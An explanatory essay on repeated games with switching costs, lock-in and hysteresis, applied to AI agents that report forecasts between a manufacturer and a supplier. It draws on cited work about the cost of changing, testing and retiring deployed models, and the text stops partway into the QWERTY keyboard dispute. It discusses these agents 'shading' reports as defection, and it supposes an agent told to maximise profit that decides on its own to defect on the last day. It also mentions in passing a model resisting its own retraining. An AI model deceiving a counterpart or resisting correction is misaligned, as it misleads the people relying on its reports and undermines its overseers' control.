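# When changing strategy costs something: cooperation, coordination and lock-in among AI systems

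## Repeated games and the cost of changing strategy

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which the best choice for each party, called a player, depends on what the others choose. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation repeatedly. A switching cost is what a player loses each time it changes what it does.

Suppose a manufacturer and a parts supplier each put an AI agent in charge of their daily dealings. Every morning the manufacturer's agent reports how many parts it expects to need, and the supplier's agent reports how many it can deliver. Each can report honestly or shade the numbers in its own company's favour. If both report honestly, both companies save money, but a company does better still if its agent shades the numbers while the other reports honestly. Changing an agent's conduct costs money, because someone has to rewrite its instructions or retrain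 the model and then test the result. Each company therefore has to work out whether the gain from cheating would cover the cost of the change, and whether responding would be worth the cost if the other side cheated first.

An *action* is what an agent does in one round of play, which here is one day. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. For an AI system, the policy is whatever its weights, instructions and tools make it do.

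### Payoff tables and equilibrium

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and a payoff table lists the payoffs for every combination of actions. Here, "cooperate" means reporting honestly and "defect" means shading the numbers. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the manufacturer's payoff and the second is the supplier's.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
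|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Manufacturer defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

*Switching costs in infinitely repeated games* (Lipman and Wang, 2009) uses these payoffs. If the supplier cooperates, the manufacturer gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the supplier defects, the manufacturer gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The manufacturer does better by defecting in either case, and the same holds for the supplier. Both therefore defect and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

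Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

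Two versions recur in the sections that follow. Version A is the one above.

| | Each, if both cooperate | Each, if both defect | Lone defector | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma A** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma B** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

In A, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. In B, the gains are 2 and 1. This difference matters a great deal for cooperation when changing strategy has a cost. In both versions, steady cooperation also beats taking turns exploiting each other, which would give each player an average of 2 in A and 2.5 in B before subtracting the cost of the changes.

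Not every conflict between agents is about cheating. Suppose the two companies' agents must also settle on a message format, a newer one (L) or an older one (R). They do well only if they match. This is a coordination game, and the first number again goes to the player choosing the row:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **R** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers come from an example in *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games* (Lipman and Wang, 2000). Both (L,L) and (R,R) are Nash equilibria, since a player who switches alone from either one creates a mismatch and gets a lower payoff. Each player gets 4 in (L,L) and 2 in (R,R), so (L,L) is *payoff dominant*, meaning that it is the best equilibrium for every player.

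It is also *risk dominant*, meaning it is the safer choice when a player does not know what the other will do. Against an opponent equally likely to choose L or R, L earns 4 or 0, an average of 2, while R earns 1 or 2, an average of 1.5. L is the better choice whenever the chance that the other player picks L is above 40 percent.

The equilibrium that is best for both players isn't always risk dominant. If the payoff of a mismatched R player rises from 1 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, (L,L) is still an equilibrium and still the best one for both. But R now averages 2.5 against the fifty-fifty opponent, so (R,R) is risk dominant, and a cautious player has a reason to choose R, the format that both like less.

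### Playing the same game again

The forecasting agents have no reason to be honest in a single round. Repeating the game might give them one, because an agent that cheats in one round can do worse in later rounds as a result.

*Discounting* determines how much future payoffs count. Let a payoff in the next round be worth δ times the same payoff now, with δ between 0 and 1. A payoff of 3 in every round, forever, is then worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, or 30 if δ is 0.9. The factor can represent impatience or the chance that the game continues for another round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash observed in comments on a draft of Flood's report that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect as a fixed rate of interest.

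Suppose both agents follow a severe policy of cooperating until the other defects, then defecting forever. In Prisoner's Dilemma A, an agent that defects gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, for a discounted total of 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. In B, an agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, and the threshold is also 1/2. So when changing strategy is free, this policy sustains cooperation equally easily in both games.

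All this assumes that neither company knows which day will be the last. Suppose instead that both know the contract will end after exactly 100 days. On day 100 there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone, so both agents defect, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this on day 99, and since being honest that day won't make the other agent honest on day 100, they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first. Solving a game from its end like this is called *backward induction*, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, the only outcome it leaves is that both agents defect in every round.

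More exactly, it leaves one *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which no player gains by departing from its policy at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten defended this stricter standard in 1975 because a Nash equilibrium can contain instructions that would be foolish to carry out. For example, a policy might always defect, except that it would start cooperating if it had itself already cooperated twice. It never cooperates, so the exception never applies, and against a partner that always defects the policy does as well as any other. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, even though following the exception would be a mistake if it ever applied. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats for the same reason, since a threat is credible only if the player who made it would want to carry it out when the time came. A switching cost makes a threat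 harder to make credible if carrying it out requires a change of action.

People seldom play as backward induction prescribes. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not defect in every round, and Nash thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to reason back through a hundred moves. In long games of known length, people behave much as they do when the length is unknown, except in the last few rounds. Backward induction also assumes, oddly, that after ninety days of unbroken cooperation each player is still certain the other will defect on the ninety-first. A small doubt about the other's rationality can make cooperation worthwhile.

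Those objections concern how well the players reason. A switching cost disrupts backward induction at its first step, even when the players reason perfectly.

### A price on each change

The standard model needs two more quantities. The *period length*, Δ, is the time between two chances to change. The *switching cost*, ε, is what a player pays for one change. The payoffs in the tables become rates per unit of time, so a round of length Δ yields Δ times the number in the table. In the version of Lipman and Wang, a player's result over the whole game is:

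total payoff = Σ [ Δ · u(aₜ) − ε · Iₜ ]

The sum runs over all rounds. The term u(aₜ) is the player's payoff from both players' actions in round t. Iₜ is 1 if the player's own action differs from its action in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The player therefore incurs no switching cost for its first action or for the other player's changes.

A supplier's agent and a manufacturer's agent play Prisoner's Dilemma A once a day for five days, with a switching cost of 3. The supplier's agent always cooperates, while the manufacturer's agent cooperates for two days and then defects for three. The manufacturer gets 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4, minus 3 for the single switch, for a total of 15. It would also have got 15 if its agent had cooperated all five days, because defecting gains only 1 a day and so takes three days to offset the switching cost.

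Giving both players the same ε is only a choice of units, even if one company's changes cost far more than the other's. One can measure each player's payoffs in multiples of that player's own switching cost, and the same analysis then applies.

Another simplification matters more for AI systems. The formula assumes that a player incurs a cost whenever its *action* changes. But a deployed agent's policy may already include a response to cheating. The agent can then switch from cooperation to defection at no extra cost, and its company pays only to replace the policy. The formula fits such an agent if each "action" is read as a whole policy and each "round" as the time between two chances to revise it. This reading is an inference from the model, which was designed with firms and prices in mind.

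The model grew out of a problem about inspectors. Filar (1985), in *Player Aggregation in the Traveling Inspector Model*, and Filar and Schultz (1986), in *The traveling inspector model*, studied an inspector who bears a cost to travel between sites, so the payoff from inspecting a site depends on which site came before. Chakrabarti (1990), in *Characterizations of the equilibrium payoffs of inertia supergames*, gave every player a switching cost larger than any possible gain in a single period. The phrase "inertia supergames" goes back at least to Marschak and Selten (1978), in *Restabilizing Responses, Inertia Supergames, and Oligopolistic Equilibria*. Lipman and Wang's contribution in 2000 was to combine a small cost with very short periods.

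### Small against the game, large against the round

A shop that changes its prices has to print new labels or menus. Lipman and Wang point out in their 2009 article that economists usually leave such costs out of their models because they are tiny compared with the firm's long-run profits. But they may be large compared with one day's profits, which is the relevant comparison when a firm decides whether a one-day change is worth making.

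The 100-day contract shows the effect if we vary only how often the companies can change what their agents do, and keep the payoffs of Prisoner's Dilemma A and the switching cost of 3. Mutual cooperation over the whole contract is worth 300 to each company, so one change always costs 1 percent of that.

| Chance to change | Δ (days) | ε/Δ | Gain from cheating in the last round only | Cost of the change |
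|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Every day | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Every hour | 1/24 | 72 | about 0.04 | 3 |

With ten-day rounds, an agent gains by cheating in the last round, and backward induction applies as usual. With daily or hourly rounds, the cost of changing strategy outweighs that gain, so an agent that has cooperated up to the last round will cooperate in that round too, even though nobody can punish it afterwards. The backward induction argument then no longer holds, because it requires certain defection in the last round. Whether this is enough to sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs, because the cost that discourages late betrayal also discourages late punishment.

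Here, frequent chances to change strategy make it less attractive to switch for a single round's gain, because each round is worth less while the cost of switching stays the same.

Only the ratio of ε to Δ matters for these results. Doubling the switching cost, the period length and the length of the contract doubles every total payoff, so no player has a reason to choose differently. Lipman and Wang derive their results by working backward from the end, so the total length does not matter as long as the game is long enough. The ratio does not have to be enormous, since their result for the coordination game above requires only that ε exceed 2Δ. At that level, moving from the worse equilibrium to the better one would not be worth its cost if the improvement lasted a single round.

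The same separation is possible in a game with no last round. In their 2009 article Lipman and Wang write the payoff as

(1 − δ) Σ δᵗ u(aₜ) − Σ δᵗ ε Iₜ

The factor (1 − δ) rescales the payoffs so that receiving 1 in every round forever is worth 1 in total. It does not rescale the switching cost. If rounds are short and δ is 0.99, a payoff of 1 in the current round adds only 0.01 to the total. A switching cost of 0.05 is then as large as five such payoffs, but only a twentieth of the total from receiving 1 in every round.

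If the factor also applied to the cost, shorter rounds would shrink payoffs and costs together, and the effect would disappear. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024), in *Folk theorems in repeated games with switching costs*, use this kind of model, with payoffs and costs on the same per-round scale, and let the cost depend on which action replaces which. They consider their version right for a growing number of rounds of fixed length, and Lipman and Wang's right for a fixed stretch of time in which players decide ever more often. Both situations can arise with AI agents. A contract that runs for more and more years at one exchange a day resembles the first. If the companies move from daily to hourly revisions within the same contract, and each revision still needs the same testing, Lipman and Wang's version is the closer match.

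## What a deployed AI system pays to change its behaviour

In the models, ε is a single number, but an AI system can change at several layers, and the cost of a change varies enormously between them. The supplier's agent can report honestly one day and slightly distort its numbers the next. Its company can rewrite the agent's instructions, retrain the underlying model, or replace that model with another.

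### The layers of change

Changing an action within a conversation or task costs the company almost nothing. If the agent reads that the manufacturer's last three forecasts were too high, it can discount the fourth, and the company pays only for the computation for an ordinary reply. Nobody has to retest the agent, because its policy hasn't changed.

Changing the instructions and tools is also cheap, at least in computing. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports model fees of between $2.80 and $10.50 on one benchmark task for five methods that search for better instructions automatically. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a way to improve an agent by changing the text it reads instead of its weights. This cost about $18 on competition mathematics, compared with about $10,000 to retrain the weights of a different model, though part of that gap may come from the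 different starting models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed deployed agents and found that people wrote the instructions for 79 percent of them, sometimes with a language model's help, while 9 percent relied on automatic optimisers. Most of the cost of changing instructions is therefore probably people's working time.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular job, which changes its weights. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini. The guide's example run costs $400 and takes six hours, two of which go to file checks, queueing, setup and safety evaluations. For a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates $9,600 in rented computing for a full round of training on human feedback. Neither the $400 nor the $9,600 includes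 the cost of collecting the data.

Fine-tuning can also fail. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) compares it with placing a stronger model's worked examples in the prompt. On simulated household tasks, the success rate was 96 percent with the examples and 94 percent with fine-tuning. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, commercial fine-tuning services failed, and an open model trained without errors but then solved no tasks. With the examples in the prompt, the success rate was 55 percent. When the same change of behaviour can be made at more than one layer of a system, ε is the lowest of the costs.

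Training a new model from scratch is the most expensive way to change a system's behaviour. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates about $26,000 in computing for a small academic model with 4 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts frontier models at $50 million to $100 million. A company that deploys an agent rarely pays this, because it switches to a model that somebody else has already trained. The switch can take very little programming. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code for changes that moved applications off retired models. The median change added 6 lines of code for applications that only send a prompt, 63 for agents with tools, 155 for systems that retrieve documents, and 693 for fine-tuned applications, whose tuning is useless on a new base model. For a simple application, replacing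 the model can take less programming than fine-tuning the old one would. Finding out how the replacement behaves costs more than the programming.

### Testing, approval, downtime and breakage

One test run of a coding agent on a standard benchmark costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and developing an agent can take dozens of runs. Hugging Face reports about $40,000 for testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks, or roughly $500 per combination. Because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, a reliable result requires repeated runs, and testing every combination eight times would cost about $320,000. Costs vary widely, and Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found a benchmark that averages $13 per evaluation but skipped another evaluation because they expected it to cost $20,000.

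*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaces the models in its products, which it has to do about once a year. One of these products answers questions in 5.3 million customer-service chats a month. Before any quality test, a candidate model had to pass an internal review of bias, privacy, licensing, running cost and regional availability. Three assessors then graded 146 answers by hand to check how far the company could trust its automatic grading. Two candidates were eliminated because they couldn't keep to the required output format. The team also tried rewriting the prompt for one of the new models, but no version was clearly better than the old prompt.

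Practice makes prompt migration faster. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that the first migration at the company Tursio took a couple of months, and that a fixed procedure cut this to a couple of weeks.

Downtime is easy to add to the game models. *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs* (Liuzzi, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) studies defenders who have to take a server offline to reconfigure it. If a change leaves a player idle for k rounds, the cost is k times the player's average payoff per round. In Prisoner's Dilemma A, where mutual cooperation yields 3 a day, two days offline add 6 to the switching cost ε. This part of the cost stays at 6 whether the company can revise its agent weekly or hourly, so it does not shrink with the period length.

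The change can also break things that relied on the old behaviour. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3 percent of those questions, with its chance of a correct answer down by at least 20 points. The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under marking that allows small differences in format. A human reader might never notice those differences, but they could stop the manufacturer's software from reading the supplier's messages.

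People and companies bear all of these costs. A model's resistance to retraining is different because the model itself acts to preserve its current behaviour or goals.

### When a change is worth its price

Research on when to retrain weighs the same costs in a setting with no opponent. A model trained on old data makes more mistakes as the world changes, and its owner has to decide when a new one is worth paying for. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost as

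total cost = eN · (α · R + Σ errorₜ), with α = c/(eN)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, R the number of retrainings, N the number of predictions per period, e the cost of one mistake, and errorₜ the error rate of the model in use in period t. The ratio α compares the cost of a change with what is at stake in one period, much as ε/Δ does in the games.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions per period and each mistake costs 50 cents, so that eN is $5,000. Retraining at $500 gives an α of 0.1, and retraining at $4,500 gives 0.9. On Australian electricity-price data, Regol and colleagues worked out the best schedule with full knowledge of the future. At 0.1 it retrained 5.6 times on average and the model was right 83 percent of the time. At 0.9 it never retrained and the model was right 66 percent of the time. Over eight periods, those accuracies give the following costs:

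| | Cost of mistakes | Total if retraining costs $500 | Total if retraining costs $4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never retrain** | $13,600 | $13,600 | $13,600 |
| **Retrain 5.6 times** | $6,800 | $9,600 | $32,000 |

Frequent retraining avoids $6,800 of mistakes, so it beats the other schedule only while each retraining costs less than about $1,200. Near that price, a schedule with one or two retrainings might beat both.

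Regol and colleagues also prove that if one more period of data never changes the error rate by more than L, the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With eight periods, an α of 0.9 and an L of 0.01, this limit is below zero, so the owner should keep the old model.

Retraining also takes time, and the old model keeps answering until its replacement is ready. Dasari (2026) simulated this delay in *When to Retrain*. When the model could make a small update after every example, no retraining rule was meaningfully better than never retraining in any of 54 comparisons. Small, frequent updates like these remove most of the difficulty of changing behaviour, unless the learning algorithm itself limits how often it changes. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings and the artificial data shifted once, suddenly or gradually, retraining on a fixed schedule gave accuracy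 8.6 to 16 percentage points higher than waiting for signs of trouble. A rule triggered by rising errors often used up its retraining budget responding to random noise, and a statistical detector missed slow changes.

Dasari tested only simple linear models that learned the right answer immediately, so the ranking may not hold for language models. Fixed schedules can also be improved. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (2025) calculates schedules that cut expected loss by up to 43 percent with the same number of updates, under particular assumptions about how long each pattern in the data lasts.

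The delays also matter for the game models. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520 to finish, so every other scheduled run was skipped. If testing a new policy takes two weeks and a company can test only one at a time, its period length is at least two weeks, however quickly its agent acts in between.

### Which layer is the "action" in the games

An agent whose policy already includes a response to cheating can retaliate without a switching cost, so the "action" that is costly to change in the games is better read as the agent's whole policy. A model that applied the cost to every change of action might wrongly imply that such an agent's threats aren't credible.

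This reading also changes the payoff table. Suppose each company commits for 30 days to one of two policies. Its agent can always defect, or it can copy, which means cooperating on the first day and then repeating whatever the other agent did the day before. With the daily payoffs of Prisoner's Dilemma A, the totals are:

| | Supplier copies | Supplier always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer copies** | 90, 90 | 58, 62 |
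| **Manufacturer always defects** | 62, 58 | 60, 60 |

Two copiers cooperate throughout and each get 3 a day. A defector facing a copier gets 4 on the first day and 2 on each of the other 29. The daily game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the monthly choice between these two policies is a coordination game, with one equilibrium where both systems copy and another where both defect. Applying a result about costly actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma to policies therefore requires working out the policies' payoffs against each other, not just relabelling actions as policies.

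The effect of a switching cost also depends on which policies are available. An agent that copies for 29 days and defects on the last one would get 91 against a copier. If the company has to rewrite and retest its agent to get that behaviour, a gain of 1 is unlikely to be worth the expense. But if the instructions simply tell the agent to maximise profit, it may work out the last-day defection by itself and carry it out without a policy change. In that case the switching cost does not block the backward induction argument, even though changing the policy is still expensive.

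| | Model of costly actions | Model of costly policies |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | One report, price or message format | The whole rule set by instructions, tools and weights |
| **Round** | One exchange between the agents | The time between two chances to revise the rule |
| **Switching cost** | The price of acting differently next time | Rewriting or retraining, testing, approval, downtime and breakage |
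| **Where it fits** | Systems that need reconfiguring before they can act differently | Agents that react freely between revisions |

The two companies' message format belongs in the middle column if it is built into their software. Pricing software belongs in the right-hand column if it reacts to competitors within hours but its owner rarely revises it.

### Who bears the cost

A switching cost deters a player only if that player bears it. With AI systems, the cost is often split among the model's developer, the company that deploys it and its users. The developer decides when to retire the model, the deploying company pays to move to another, and users deal with whatever breaks. Kim estimates that 82 percent of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, though not all of those applications had visibly failed. One that had, a dog-breed identifier, answered "Golden Retriever"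 to everything. Only 8 percent of the moves were to another provider, so the developer loses little business by retiring a model.

Developers can also remove a way of changing a system's behaviour altogether. On January 6, 2027, OpenAI will stop the remaining customers of its self-serve fine-tuning service from starting new training jobs. Models they have already tuned will remain available only until their base models are retired. Those customers will then need another provider or some other arrangement to change a model's weights.

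Forced retirements also violate the standard model's assumption that keeping the same strategy costs nothing. When an AI model is retired, the company deploying it has to choose and test a replacement, even if it wants its agent to behave as before. Changing the agent's behaviour at the same time may add little to the cost. At a company like Verint, this would make the yearly replacement the cheapest time to abandon an old policy or break an agreement.

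### Whether falling prices make the cost negligible

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continues, ε might become too small to matter.

But as in the 100-day contract, only the ratio of ε, the cost of changing policy, to one period's gain from cheating matters. Suppose changing policy costs $3,000, cheating brings in $1,000 a month, and the company revises its agent monthly. The cost is then three times one period's gain. If the cost falls to $300 and revisions stay monthly, a single month of cheating pays for the change, and the objection is right. If the company also starts revising its agent every three days, one period's gain falls to about $100 and the ratio is 3 again.

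Testing has not become cheaper along with computing, either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose because newer models use more computation per question. Researchers can shrink ordinary question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 without changing how models rank, but Hugging Face reports reductions by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 for tests of agents. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one evaluator of frontier AI safety would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each to build a harder security test. Approval also takes time from managers and lawyers, which cheaper chips do little to reduce.

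A company can always test less, though. Some outside safety testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Of the code changes that Kim collected, only 4.5 percent mentioned a test suite in their descriptions. A company that skips testing spends very little when it decides to change, but may pay for the breakage later. Its ε therefore depends partly on its own standards, and to judge how firmly the company is tied to its present policy, a partner would have to know how much testing it insists on.

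## What lock-in is: three reasons a pattern can persist

How firmly a switching cost ties a company to its present policy depends on how much a change would bring in, and for how long. Suppose a change would raise a company's payoff by g per day, the contract has s days left, and the other company keeps doing what it does now. The change then pays only if

g · s > ε

With a gain of 2 a day and a switching cost of 30, a company needs more than 15 days to come out ahead.

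In the message-format game, suppose the supplier uses the newer format L and gets 0 a day, while the manufacturer uses the older format R and gets 1. The manufacturer would gain 3 a day by moving to L, where each company gets 4, and the supplier would gain 2 a day by moving to R, where each gets 2. If ε is 30 and more than 15 days remain, either company would gain more than ε by moving, provided the other stayed put. With between 10 and 15 days left, only the manufacturer would. With less than 10 days left, neither would, so neither moves and the mismatch lasts until the contract ends. Lipman and Wang call this kind of standstill near the end of a game the "lock-in effect".

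With an AI system, s may be shorter than the contract. A company that fine-tunes a model two months before the model is shut down has only those two months to recover the cost.

### Frozen, held by expectations, or justified

Lock-in is a pattern of behaviour that persists because no agent gains enough from changing to outweigh the cost or risk. This can happen for different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

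The late mismatch is *frozen*, meaning that each company would gain from changing, but less than the change would cost. *Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation* (Boncinelli, Muscillo and Pin, 2021) mentions a similar case in which a team formed by mistake can survive because leaving is costly, even though a member would rather work alone.

A pattern can also be *held by expectations*. If both companies use R, a company that moves to L alone drops from 2 a day to 0. It would lose by moving even if the change were free, so making changes cheaper doesn't help while each company expects the other to stay. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that shared history gives people mutually consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. The same expectations can keep them at the worse of two equilibria.

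Finally, staying put can be *justified*, because even a joint move would not repay its total cost. If both companies move from R to L, each gains 2 a day and pays ε, so each benefits only if 2s exceeds ε, which here means that more than 15 days remain. With less time, they are right to keep the older format, even though they would have chosen L at the start.

These reasons can overlap. The table uses a switching cost of 30 per company. The third column assumes that the other company never responds, and leaves out the mover's own switching cost.

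| Formats now | Days left | Best gain from moving alone | Combined gain if both end up on L | Combined cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 3 | 9 | 21 | 30 | Frozen, and justified |
| Mismatch | 8 | 24 | 56 | 30 | Frozen, but not justified |
| Mismatch | 12 | 36 | 84 | 30 | The R user moves |
| Both R | 12 | −24 | 48 | 60 | Held by expectations, and justified |
| Both R | 100 | −200 | 400 | 60 | Held by expectations, but not justified |

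In the second row, the manufacturer would pay 30 to gain 24, so it stays with R. But its move would also bring the supplier 32. One way out of a bad pattern like this is for the supplier to contribute a little more than 6 towards the cost, which would leave both better off.

The last row depends on the other company never responding. If the manufacturer moves to L with 100 days left and stays there, the supplier can gain 3 a day by following, which covers its switching cost in 10 days. A manufacturer that is confident the supplier will follow can risk moving first, and being known to stay put after a move gives a company bargaining power. The older format survives only while neither company trusts the other to follow. That distrust is more reasonable if a mismatched R user gets 3 a day instead of 1, because the follower then gains only 1 a day and needs more than 30 days to recover the switching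 cost.

Real cases often combine the expense of physical changes with a problem of expectations. According to *Path Dependence*, an overview on the economic history site EH.net, new railways nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. Once a line was built, its owners were reluctant to convert it unless their neighbours converted too, so converting meant coordinating with the neighbours as well as paying for the work.

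### Equilibrium relative to a status quo

The threshold rule also has a version for games that players play only once. Guney and Richter (2022), in *Games with switching costs and endogenous references*, define a *switching cost Nash equilibrium* as a set of choices from which no player wants to move after subtracting the cost of moving. For each player and every alternative, this requires

u(current choice) ≥ u(alternative) − D(alternative, current choice)

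where D is the cost of going from the current choice to the alternative, and the other players' choices stay fixed. Every ordinary Nash equilibrium passes this test, since a change that doesn't pay when it is free won't pay at a price. The condition matches the threshold rule if the payoffs are daily and D is ε/s, the switching cost spread over the remaining days.

The definition gives different results for the two Prisoner's Dilemmas when any change of strategy costs 1.5. In A, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because cheating a cooperator gains only 1, but one-sided exploitation isn't, because the victim would gain 2 by defecting too. In B, the two gains are reversed, so one-sided exploitation is an equilibrium and mutual cooperation isn't. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in both games. At a cost of 2 or more, so is every other combination.

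The cost of switching can also depend on which choice replaces which. Guney and Richter give the example of hide-and-seek on a grid of two rows and two columns. Either player can change row or column for free, but changing both at once costs at least as much as finding the hider is worth. Without costs, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose squares at random, and the seeker succeeds a quarter of the time. With costs, the players can also remain at opposite corners, where the seeker never succeeds. Every free move leaves the seeker in the wrong place, and moving to the hider's corner would bring no net gain. A company could get stuck in the same way if it can easily change its agent's instructions or tools separately, but has to repeat the full approval process when it changes both.

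Switching costs also differ in whether a small change costs less than a large one. In the economist Roy Radner's *ε-equilibrium* (1980), players tolerate any shortfall up to a fixed amount, which Guney and Richter interpret as a flat fee for any change. In their own model, the cost grows with the size of the change. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent, and 5 of them still cooperate although defecting would bring in 1 more per copy. Switching those 5 to defection would bring in 5 more in total. The company leaves them alone if the switch has a flat fee of 10, but switches them all if the fee is 0.1 per copy, or 0.5 in total. Retraining weights that all the copies share is closer to the flat fee, while reconfiguring separate installations is closer to the cost per copy.

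Guney and Richter's definition identifies the patterns that nobody would leave, but which of them a group will reach depends on where the players start. *Costly switching from a status quo* (Guney and Richter, 2018) models an agent that starts from a given choice and picks the best option after subtracting the cost of switching to it. This fits a deployed AI system more closely, because the system already has a policy when its owner considers a change.

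When switching is costly, a company that starts with a worse policy can end up with a better one. Suppose three policies are worth 0, 2 and 4, and any change costs 3. A company with the worst policy switches to the best, for a net payoff of 1. A company with the middle policy keeps it, because switching to the best would net only 1, less than the 2 it already has. The first company ends up with the better policy, but is worse off than the second once the cost of switching is counted.

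*Public Goods Games with Costly Switching from a Status Quo* (Güney, 2018) applies the model to contributions to a shared fund. Suppose each dollar in the fund returns 50 cents to every member, and a member usually contributes 60 cents. Giving nothing would save the member 30 cents. The member therefore keeps giving 60 cents if any change costs a flat 40 cents, but stops giving if it costs 20 cents. With a flat cost, nobody cuts a contribution only partway, because a member who pays to change does best by giving nothing. An agent's cooperation may therefore end without its partner seeing any decline first.

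Lock-in among the players can benefit others. Guney and Richter (2022) model two firms that earn more the more their products differ in quality. When changing quality is free, one firm chooses the lowest quality and the other the highest. At intermediate switching costs, the lower-quality firm can also remain at a higher quality than it would like, which reduces both firms' profits and leaves consumers better off. At high switching costs, any pair of qualities can persist, and if consumers' tastes vary enough, some of those pairs are worse for both consumers and firms.

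### Waiting when the gain is uncertain

The threshold rule treats the gain as known. If the gain is uncertain and a company can learn more about it by waiting, the company may do better not to switch yet, even when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

Suppose a change costs 30 and 100 days remain. The gain is equally likely to be 1 a day or −0.2 a day, an average of 0.4, and the company will learn which it is after ten days whether or not it changes. Changing now has an expected value of 40 − 30 = 10. If the company waits, there is an even chance that it learns the gain is 1, changes, and nets 90 − 30 = 60. Otherwise it doesn't change and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 30 on average, three times as much as changing now.

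If the gain were certain, 0.3 a day would be enough to justify changing. If it is uncertain, with the same spread of 0.6 either side of the average, the average has to reach about 0.76 a day before changing at once is better than waiting.

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, models this for a firm whose product's price follows a random walk, drifting up and down unpredictably. The firm pays one cost to enter the market and another to leave it. It enters only when the price is above its running costs plus interest on the entry cost, and leaves only when the price is below its running costs minus interest on the exit cost. Between these two prices, firms outside the market stay out and firms inside stay in. Two otherwise identical firms can therefore behave differently at the same price because one was already in the market and the other wasn't, an effect economists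 call *hysteresis*. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when the costs of entry and exit were small.

In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) describes how firms put off investments that already look profitable and also stay in business for long periods at a loss. The theory helps to explain both behaviors. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) extends the analysis to other kinds of uncertainty. The range of inaction tends to widen as the costs rise, but greater volatility doesn't always widen it, because the effect depends on the process that produces the volatility.

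Waiting is also worth less if the company learns nothing from it. A company can learn while it waits by testing a new message format offline or watching others use it. If it can find out how much it would gain only by deploying the format, the reason to delay in the example above disappears. When the main uncertainty is whether the partner will follow, each company may wait for the other to switch first, leaving both on the format they like less.

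### The dispute over the keyboard

The best-known supposed case of harmful lock-in is QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it had survived because typewriter makers adopted it early, even though August Dvorak's layout was far better. Dvorak machines were hard to find because few people had trained on them, which in turn kept others from training. David repeated a claim that a typist who retrained would recover the cost within ten days.

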